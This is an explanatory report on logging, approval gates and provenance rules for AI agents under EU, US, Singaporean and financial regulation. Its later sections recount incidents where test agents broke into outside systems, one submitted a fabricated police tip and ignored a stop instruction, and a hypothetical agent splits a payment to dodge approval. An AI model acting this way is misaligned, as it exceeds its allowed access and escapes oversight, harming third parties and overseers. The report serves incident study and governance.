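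According to the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, the delay was due to late standards and guidance and to member states that were slow to set up their supervisory authorities. Standards matter because once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. Without one, each provider has to decide what an appropriate level of traceability means, without knowing whether inspectors will agree. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the European draft on logging from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, was due to go out for comment in February 2025 but did not do so until 28 May 2026.

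The regulation also confirms a generous exemption for existing products. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring agent in November 2027, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new rules until the design changes significantly. Vendors update agents often, so many may lose the exemption quickly, but it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant design change.

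The first harmonised standard under the Act arrived in October 2026. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), it covers providers' quality management systems under Article 17, not logging. On 27 November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these standards are developed. Openness matters for Article 12 because its wording is so general that the people who write the standard will in practice decide much of what providers log.

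### ISO/IEC 24970, clause by clause

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, provides the technical groundwork. CEN and CENELEC are adopting it in parallel, and part of the draft that went to a vote in November 2025 is public as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In the draft, "shall" marks a binding requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility.

Clause 5 mostly describes logs, with long lists of what they "can" include, from sensor data to error messages, but it also sets general requirements. Logging functions "shall enable traceability between multiple events and log entries", but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. The organisation must also identify its requirements for integrity and confidentiality, and protect the information.

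The strictest requirements in clause 5 are for documentation. Where applicable, the technical documentation "shall" explain and justify the criteria for choosing which events to log, specify any interaction with human controllers, and define the log's data structures. It must also state how the system handles failures, such as a full log memory. An auditor could then check whether the software drops entries when it is busy, as ordinary tracing tools do. The documentation also shows what a provider chose not to record and why, which may be more useful than another list of fields.

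Under clause 6, risk "shall" guide which events the system detects, which of them are relevant and which it logs. The logs "shall" represent those events accurately. Oddly, entries "should" have timestamps, but a timestamp "shall" be as accurate and precise as the event requires. Entries "should" follow the order of events where technically feasible. The draft allows more frequent logging when needed, for example during a cyberattack.

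Clause 7 sets out three groups of triggers:

| Group | Triggers in the draft |
|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, potential attacks, users' requests and their outcomes, transmission of user information |
| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, model drift (a change in performance over time), logging for model development |
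| Human oversight | Interventions by users or operators |

Clause 8 separates required information from recommended information. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German engineering association, lists the clause's contents as error codes, messages and severity, along with the failed operation and any retries, escalation and recovery. It also lists times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. A record of retries would help an investigator, but the emphasis is on errors, and a payment to a fraudster can go through without causing an error.

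Clause 9 covers storage and access. According to VDE, a company needs long-term storage and secure backups only for logs it must keep for legal or regulatory reasons. Governance rules determine who can read, write or delete entries. Third parties can have access if they have permission, can store the logs securely and will delete them when they no longer need them.

Annex A offers an information model, a sample structure for log data. The annex is "informative", meaning optional, so two companies could both follow the standard and still produce logs that an auditor can't read with the same software.

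The ISO/IEC standard *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* reached its final draft stage in June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). It was still at that stage in December, and its wording may have changed since the public draft.

### What prEN 18229-1 adds

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for any AI system, in any country. Smith explains that it supplies the technical foundation, while the European draft, prEN 18229-1, adds the regulatory context and an annex that maps the draft's clauses to the Act. The draft cites ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, so a provider may have to follow parts of the international standard to meet the European one.

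It also adds a requirement that the provider determine how much traceability the system needs by answering questions about the harm it could cause. If the harm is irreversible, the provider has to keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. For some systems, that could be much longer than the Act's six months. For example, a rejected applicant might discover a pattern of discrimination only a year later, after comparing experiences with others.

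The draft's definition of an event suits agents better than its examples do. The examples, which include temperature readings, devices switching on and off, and changes in processor use, suggest that the drafters were thinking mainly of machines. But the definition also covers an expected change that doesn't happen, so a payment that goes ahead without the usual approval would count as an event, even though the approval system did nothing.

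The draft's definition of traceability also limits what the standard can do for agent records. It defines traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or the provider to check that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Those checks serve a product inspector, but someone investigating a payment needs to know who authorised it and where the account number came from. A log could meet the definition without containing either.

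CEN-CENELEC also define harm as injury, damage to health or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these. Providers decide what to log based on risk, so a company's loss of 48,000 euros would probably not be a reason to record anything.

The 12-week vote on prEN 18229-1 began on 28 May, according to ISS's Serbian standards listing, *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026), so it should have ended around 20 August. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027, six months before the first high-risk rules apply. The Commission would still have to cite the standard before complying with it created a presumption of conformity. Another delay like the last one would leave providers with a legal duty but no harmonised standard for meeting it.

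A separate draft standard, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. It was open for comment in Germany until 7 October 2026, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists it at 105.20 euros and up. Detailed rules for approval gates would fit in this standard.

### The invoice under the draft standard

Suppose the payments agent were high-risk after all, and its provider did only the minimum needed to follow the public draft of ISO/IEC 24970. The middle column gives the most relevant wording from clauses 5 and 6.

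| Record | Wording in the draft | What the provider might leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Sources of information "can" include communication between the system and its components | The amount and account number sent to the payment tool |
| Delegation chain | Logging "can" involve data from interacting AI systems, such as hand-offs of decisions | The link from the clerk through the payments agent to the invoice reader |
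| Approval | Logs "can" include decisions, such as approving a transaction | The exact payment order that the manager approved |
| Tamper evidence | The organisation "shall" identify its integrity requirements, and logging "can" include checks for tampering | A hash chain, or a copy of the hashes outside the company |
| Order of events | Entries "should" have timestamps and follow the order of events | Proof that the approval came before the payment |

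The log would still record the clerk's instruction and its outcome, because user requests and request outcomes are both triggers in clause 7. The manager's approval might count as human oversight. An investigator could probably tell that the clerk asked for a payment, that a manager responded and that the task finished. But the default trace of the invoice run showed roughly the same things, and they weren't enough to reveal that the agent had paid a different account from the one the manager approved.

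No trigger in clause 7 specifically covers an agent using a tool or handing work to another agent, so a provider would have to record these steps only if its own risk assessment called for it. A careful provider's assessment would, because agents do damage through tool calls. A careless provider could write an assessment that found little risk and then conform with a thin log. An inspector who challenged that assessment would have to argue about risk instead of pointing to a missing field.

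The draft works better for the hiring agent. Unfair rejection interferes with fundamental rights, so the risk assessment should lead the provider to log the application, the score and any human decision. Unwanted bias is itself a trigger for logging. The Act was written with this kind of system in mind, and the trouble comes from extending the same text to agents that act through other software.

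Flexibility is useful because a requirement to log every tool call would burden a hiring system that makes thousands of harmless database searches. But the standard could keep its risk-based approach and still set a minimum for a few consequential actions, much as Article 12(3) does for biometric identification. The minimum record set out earlier would be a reasonable starting point.

### The Product Liability Directive

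The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, could make logs important for some agents that the high-risk rules don't cover. It applies to products that go on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People who suffer certain kinds of harm from a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence.

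A claimant would normally struggle to prove that an agent was defective, since the manufacturer has the prompts, the tests and often the logs. Article 9 therefore requires the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has if the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could be a burden for a company with a million raw spans.

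Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches mandatory safety rules intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

The directive's recitals apply the second presumption to products that lack the logging functions required by law. A provider that ignored Article 12 could therefore face a fine from a regulator and also start a court case at a disadvantage. A court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove.

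The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions, and a good log may be its best means of doing so, which gives it a reason to keep records even without a logging duty. The incentive is imperfect. Because a manufacturer can disclose only evidence that it has, a cynical one might keep no logs and hope to avoid the first presumption, but it would then have little to offer if the court presumed a defect because of complexity. Claimants have three years to sue from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and in most cases they must sue within ten years of the product going on the market. A manufacturer that deletes its logs after six months may therefore lack the evidence to defend itself when a claim arrives.

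The directive wouldn't help the supplier that never received the 48,000 euros it invoiced, because only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used for professional purposes. It would apply if a personal AI assistant deleted a family's photographs. Liability also falls mainly on the manufacturer, but the deployer may hold the only record of who approved the action.

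### The Commission's questions to Anthropic and OpenAI

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which already apply, can also cover agent records. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and track, document and report serious incidents. These duties apply to the model's developer even if no customer uses the model for a high-risk purpose.

The first big test of the European rules came when AI models attacked outside organisations during safety testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Both companies had briefed the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official said the incidents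 showed how important it was for developers to monitor their systems.

The Commission followed up in October with requests for information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of annual sales.

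Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover the incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources argued instead that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

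The official's reading makes practical sense, since an exemption for laboratory work shouldn't protect a company whose experiment damages someone else's systems. The legal text supports that reading less clearly. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial that gathers data outside the laboratory, which doesn't describe an accidental escape. The Commission's case looks stronger for any model that was already on sale when the company tested it, because the exemption covers only work before a model reaches the market.

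Either way, the Commission needs to find out which model was running, when it left the test environment and which European systems it reached. So far it has relied largely on what the companies tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also covers, The Future Society and other groups object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them. Checking them in these incidents would mean comparing the companies' logs with records kept by the organisations their agents attacked.

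## Voluntary frameworks and sector rules outside the EU

Voluntary American and Singaporean guidance on agents recommends fuller records than the EU's AI Act requires. Financial firms, however, have binding duties to keep records. These duties predate AI agents, and they cover agents only because they cover every order, message or payment, whether a person or a machine made it.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

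NIST's AI centre, CAISI, launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three kinds of work: voluntary guidelines that industry can turn into standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' identity and security. Organisations do not have to follow the results. The National Science Foundation and other federal bodies are partners, according to ExecutiveGov.

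So far the initiative has produced more questions than specifications. It began with a request for information on agent security and the NCCoE's concept paper on identity, which led to the ten tenets in October. A March report by NIST (2026) on monitoring AI systems in use, based on three workshops and a literature review, also mostly listed gaps and open questions.

According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST may update or supplement SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs, to cover telemetry, provenance and forensic evidence from AI. It is also considering guidance on incidents in which an AI system causes harm without a security breach, for example if the payments agent misread an account number.

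These plans came out of a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants asked for common formats for documenting incidents and for records of agents' reasoning. They also noted that an AI system may behave differently when investigators try to reproduce an incident, which is a good reason to keep evidence from the original event.

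### The October practices on control incidents

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. They are mainly for organisations that work with highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers.

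The document defines a "control incident" as an event in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures that serve to limit the task or ensure human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. National Law Review explains that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and messages to outsiders.

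An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. Suppose the payments agent splits the 48,000-euro invoice into five payments to get under the approval threshold. That would probably be a control incident if nobody told it to, but not if an attacker did so through text hidden in the attachment, even though the payments and the loss could be identical. An investigator would therefore need to trace the inputs before classifying the incident. Parnes criticises the exclusion of prompt injection, and the criticism seems fair for a company that uses agents, since it needs to respond to both kinds of incident in much the same way.

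The practices on evidence are more specific than anything in the public ISO/IEC draft. They ask organisations to:

- keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that are sufficient to reconstruct the agent's path, tool calls and reasoning
- preserve model weights, test environments, network logs, and rejected actions and tool calls, as far as an investigation needs them
- monitor the model, its harness, the host computer and the network, and keep the agent away from the monitors and logs
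- have people verify the key facts, and cross-check them with models from a different family
- confirm that logging works before restarting an agent, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it

"Tamper-resistant" is a weaker term than "tamper-evident". A log can be hard to alter and still give an outsider no way to check whether someone has altered it.

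Parnes also complains that the four monitored layers omit identity systems and access tokens, whose logs the agent doesn't write. ExecutiveGov notes that the document does refer to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. But logs independent of the agent belong on the main list.

Human approval applies mainly to a whole training run, evaluation or deployment, which can't start or resume until senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. That is sensible for a laboratory, but it wouldn't stop an agent from making a particular payment.

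Ignoring the practices carries no penalty in itself. A lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, writing in National Law Review, expects them to become a benchmark for reasonable care and the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. This is plausible for AI developers, but a court might be slower to hold an ordinary company to practices written for AI laboratories. The lawyer also advises companies to reconcile the demand for preserved evidence with privacy law before an incident occurs.

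### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the two-page text sets out four layers of oversight for advanced models:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They should also ensure that models don't hack or access other systems in unintended ways.
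2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to several deadlines. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They made a weaker commitment to "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

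Little is known about the minimum standards. The White House has said that the controls will monitor models' alignment in critical areas so that models don't access digital or technical systems unexpectedly, but it has announced no log fields, retention periods or approval rules. Business Standard adds that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, although the six companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Each company could therefore adopt a different minimum.

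An auditor needs records of what the models did to assess whether detection works, so the third layer probably requires logs in practice. The companies could make the audits comparable by adopting the evidence list from the October practices as their minimum.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A signatory that missed a deadline would mainly face embarrassment. If it falsely claimed in public to have complied, the Federal Trade Commission might treat the claim as deceptive. None of this applies to a company that only uses an agent to pay invoices.

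### Binding American rules outside finance

Federal agencies must follow the OMB memorandum on security logs. Help Net Security reports that CISA, in its accompanying guide, tells agencies to decide which data must stay searchable, which only needs to be retrievable, and which must be stored unalterably as evidence. CISA also encourages critical infrastructure operators to use the guide, but they don't have to.

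The best-known state AI laws deal mainly with developers' safety plans and automated decisions about people, and don't specify what an agent's log should contain. Some state rules do require relevant records. California's employment regulations, which took effect in October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated-decision systems for four years. That would include data from an agent that screens job applicants, but not from the payments agent.

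A December 2025 US executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Mondaq's *From Fragmented To Framework* points out that companies still have to follow those laws in the meantime, and that a single national policy would need action by Congress.

### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore launched a governance framework specifically for AI agents on 22 January 2026. SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* describes it as a set of guidelines, so it carries no penalties of its own. The current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), dates from 20 May and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. It is meant for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them.

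The framework recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, with four kinds of trigger:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
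- limits that users set for themselves, such as a maximum price for purchases

Taken literally, the second trigger would cover every e-mail and small refund, but an example elsewhere in the framework requires approval only for payments above a set amount. In one of the framework's case studies, the software firm Dayos scored its internal IT requests by the severity of a mistake, whether staff could reverse it, and whether human review was practical, then sorted them into three groups. Its agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, subject to audits every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent may not touch the remaining 10%. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so the case shows that such sorting is workable but not whether it is safe.

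IMDA also says that approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. A reviewer might edit a complicated plan instead of just accepting or rejecting it, and might have to give written reasons for a high-risk decision. If the approval system fails or nobody is available, the agent should not act. To check that oversight still works, companies should track how often reviewers override the agent, how quickly they respond, and whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. The framework says only that a low override rate "may signal" rubber-stamping.

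Its advice on records is less detailed. Companies should give each agent a unique identity tied to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and record delegations of authority and the capacity in which the agent acts. They should log high-risk activities first, such as payments and changes to databases. Nobody should be able to delete records of failed or problematic runs. When buying an agent, a company should ask the vendor for logs of tool calls and access, and consider another product or a narrower use if the vendor can't supply them.

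On provenance, the framework recommends "taint tracing", in which designers map how untrusted data could move through a system. Such a map could show that text from an outside e-mail can reach the payment tool, but not which e-mail supplied the account number for a particular invoice. A company would still need a provenance record of the run to find that out.

At Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, technical controls limit what a payroll agent can do. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a signed credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expenses and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. A tamper-evident ledger records each step, including the blocked ones. The director delegates within fixed limits, as with AP2's open mandates, but doesn't approve each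 final payment. A false account number could therefore still get through if neither the credential nor the hardware's checks cover it.

### International principles and Chinese guidance

Singapore also hosted an international scientific exchange on AI safety in May 2026. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped write the resulting consensus, which includes ten principles for managing agents. Its auditability principle is that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. The work falls to three parties:

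- Agent developers build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. They also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.
- Deployers adapt the logging to their own use, make it tamper-evident, protect the logs, and set up monitoring and alerts.
- Whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents, keeps the records coherent across agents and organisations.

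The third duty is valuable because the party that holds it may be the only one able to connect the records. In the invoice run, that would be the company, because it operates both agents. If a vendor coordinated them, the vendor would hold the duty, and the company would need a contract that gave it access to the records.

Some of the developers' duties are hard to meet. The reasoning records are supposed to show rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions, but a model's stated reasoning is unreliable evidence of that influence. The consensus also describes regulators as converging on automatic, tamper-evident audit trails. This overstates the EU's requirements, because Article 12 requires automatic logs but does not mention tamper evidence.

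The principles are not law, and contributors presented them as a shared baseline for a field whose practices are still changing. In 2025 the NSA and international partners issued guidance recommending provenance tracking and digital signatures for data that organisations use to develop, test and run AI systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026). Digital signatures would help an agent check where a document came from but wouldn't record what the agent did with it.

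In a 2026 implementation guide on agents, China's internet regulator called for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, deployment method, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. Such a register could help someone harmed by an agent find out who is responsible for it, though not what happened in a particular run. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, asks operators in a framework to keep logs of system and user activity. The national computer emergency team recommends a complete audit log for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent.

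### What financial supervisors expect

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms, first discussed the risks of AI agents in its 2026 oversight report. Debevoise & Plimpton's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) explains that FINRA's rules are technology-neutral, so a firm remains responsible for compliance when it uses AI. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider how to monitor agents' access to systems and data, where to put a human in the loop, how to track actions and decisions, and how to restrict what agents do. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* reports that FINRA also urged firms to log prompts and outputs.

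These mildly worded suggestions are not new rules, but the annual report signals where FINRA is likely to focus its enforcement, according to Financial Planning's *FINRA puts AI under microscope in latest regulatory oversight report*. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel firms that break its existing rules on supervision and records. It may also issue further guidance, since it asked firms in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* to report how they use agents, including agents that execute trades.

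Several existing rules already catch what agents do at a brokerage firm:

| Existing rule | What it requires | What it misses about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| SEC rule on order records | A record of each brokerage order, even if unexecuted, with its terms, times and the person responsible for the account | The agent's version, instructions and inputs |
| SEC rule on communications | Copies of business communications, and any approvals of them, for three years | Tool calls that send no message |
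| SEC rule on electronic records | Storage that nobody can alter, or an audit trail of every change and deletion | Events that the firm never recorded |
| FINRA rule on retail communications | In most cases, approval by a qualified principal before use, and a record of who approved it and when | Whether the principal read it carefully |

The last rule is the closest to an approval gate for agents. If an agent writes a marketing letter for a large group of retail investors, a named person normally has to approve it first. The firm must also record the source of any chart or statistical table in the letter, which is a small but compulsory provenance record. For trades, another SEC rule requires brokers with direct market access to have automated controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits. Automation makes sense here because a person couldn't review thousands of orders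 a second.

It is less clear whether a prompt or a message between two agents counts as a business communication. A cautious firm would keep any that relate to an order or a customer. The law firm Snell & Wilmer, in *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, advises firms to ensure that an AI system's automatic responses to security threats are logged, supervised and reversible. It warns that otherwise, fixing a security problem could breach the record-keeping rules.

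Banking supervisors have been less explicit about agents. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, say that federal banking agencies increasingly expect firms to address unauthorised actions, mishandled data and poor supervision. They recommend distinguishing what an agent can access from what it has authority to do. For most transfers of $3,000 or more, older law requires American banks to keep the customer's name, the amount, the date and the payment instructions for five years. If the invoice payment went through such a bank, an investigator could check the company's log against the bank's record, but that record wouldn't show that an agent sent the instructions.

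Supervisors elsewhere also rely mainly on guidance. The Financial Stability Board and IOSCO documents call for clear triggers and suitable levels of human involvement, but they bind a firm only if its national supervisor turns them into rules.

### Pressure from customers and insurers

A company may follow a voluntary standard because a customer demands it. Brian Kuan, who develops an open-source logging tool for agents, says in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) that vendors adopt such tools because they help close deals. He says that a private standard, AIUC-1, now requires tamper-evident logging while agents run, and that insurers are starting to ask similar questions. Kuan has a financial interest in these claims because he plans to sell a service that stores outside copies of the log's hashes. He also says that the tool's early users are mostly engineers and security researchers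 trying it out, which suggests that the commercial pressure is still weak.

### The frameworks compared

Provenance is the least developed of the five points in the table. Under the Singapore principles, developers should record how information influenced decisions, but only FINRA's very narrow rule on charts and tables requires a record of sources.

| Framework | Log content | Tamper evidence | Approval gates | Provenance | Legal force |
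|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Standards Initiative and related NIST tenets | No standard fields yet | Tenets call for a tamper-evident trail | People become involved when stakes rise | Concept paper proposes tracking the source of inputs | Voluntary |
| October practices | Tool calls, reasoning, network logs and rejected actions | Tamper-resistant logs beyond the agent's reach | Leaders accept the risk of a whole run | Indirect, through preserved environments and logs | Voluntary |
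| White House Accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Voluntary |
| Singapore's framework (IMDA) | High-risk activities first, plus delegations | Nobody can delete records of failures | Four kinds of trigger, and no action if the approval system fails | Mapping of untrusted data at the design stage | Voluntary |
| International principles from Singapore | Inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning | Deployers provide it | Based on risk, and looser for agents with a good record | Influence of retrieved information | Voluntary |
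| OMB rule for federal agencies | Security logs | Protected logs, with unalterable storage where evidence requires it | None for agents' actions | Links from AI summaries to original records, in CISA's guide | Binding on agencies |
| SEC and FINRA rules | Orders and business communications | Unalterable storage or an audit trail of changes | Most retail communications | Sources of charts and tables | Binding on brokerage firms |

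## Evidence from agent incidents and from older logging mandates

The invoice fraud is hypothetical, but companies and governments have investigated several real incidents in which agents did things nobody wanted. The four cases below aren't a representative sample, since two come from AI developers' own tests and the public knows about them only because somebody disclosed them. But they show what records investigators had, and whether better logs, an approval gate or provenance records would have helped.

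### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Anthropic ran an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending information to the Philadelphia police. The model filled in the form, leaving the optional name and contact fields blank. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who fitted the description near a street named on the page, but the page hadn't described any suspect.

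The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police, who hadn't known about the tip, called the delay unacceptable. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that they then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to investigators.

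From the first day, Anthropic had the transcript of the run and the police had the submission, so more detailed logs would hardly have shortened the delay. An automatic alert might have shortened it, because software can detect that an agent has submitted a form on a live website without judging what the form says.

An approval gate on messages to outsiders would have prevented the incident. The model's instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms. But having a person approve every form in an automated test would make little sense. Blocking all submissions, or testing on copies of websites, would take less work and be safer.

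In another test, Anthropic did tell Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission. The model submitted the form several times anyway because it expected one more confirmation page. This illustrates why a gate shouldn't depend on the model following an instruction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of all the cases it covers as "minimal".

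Provenance would have helped the police more than it would have helped Anthropic. If the tip had carried a label naming the agent and its operator, the police could have rejected the tip and called Anthropic the same day. But a tip line has to accept anonymous messages, so the police couldn't require a label, and it would have to come from the agent's side.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

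| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails an address that Services Australia, the responsible agency, uses for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the e-mail, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
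| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |

The notification came 84 days after the breach, which happened on 18 June US time. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the incident and at least 29 more to report it. Better logs could have shortened only the time to detection, and a legal deadline would have been more useful for reducing the delay in reporting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an inquiry that the company had learned to inform people "even with partial information" and would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

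The first notification was also wrong on an important point. OpenAI's e-mail said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. On 18 September a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this and described the incident as low impact. Ten days later OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company's statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes at length, says the model ran commands and retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI still found no access to individual patient records.

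This is the best real-world argument so far for having a second log writer outside the agent operator's control. Services Australia didn't have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account, because it could search its own logs for activity the e-mail had left out. But nobody had noticed the breach from those logs in June. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government would also investigate why its systems had failed to detect the breach.

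Requiring approval for every web request would be unworkable in a training programme with billions of runs. Automatic monitoring is more realistic, and OpenAI has since added it. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that real-time monitoring helped the company alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. This is only one case, but 48 hours is a large improvement on 84 days.

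Provenance records could have offered another chance to catch the breach. The agent was supposed to answer its question from published statistics. If its answer had included a list of the files the agent used, software could have flagged any that weren't public.

### Transcripts that nobody had read

Anthropic had a similar problem with its own records. Before July 2026, it generally checked evaluations by running automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the company began a wider search and found incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The earliest incident it reported, a week after the search began, dated from April.

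That search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It missed a set that also had internet access, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. In August the company found another incident there, from January. The delays before the developers found these incidents were long:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | Delay |
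|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system | January | August | About seven months |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first reported incidents | April | Late July | About three months |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

Better logs would have helped with the missed set. Anthropic had to work out which tests had internet access, and some of its assumptions were wrong. A network log would have shown directly which test machines had connected to outside addresses. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic in a letter whether anyone had collected such logs and who was responsible for reviewing them.

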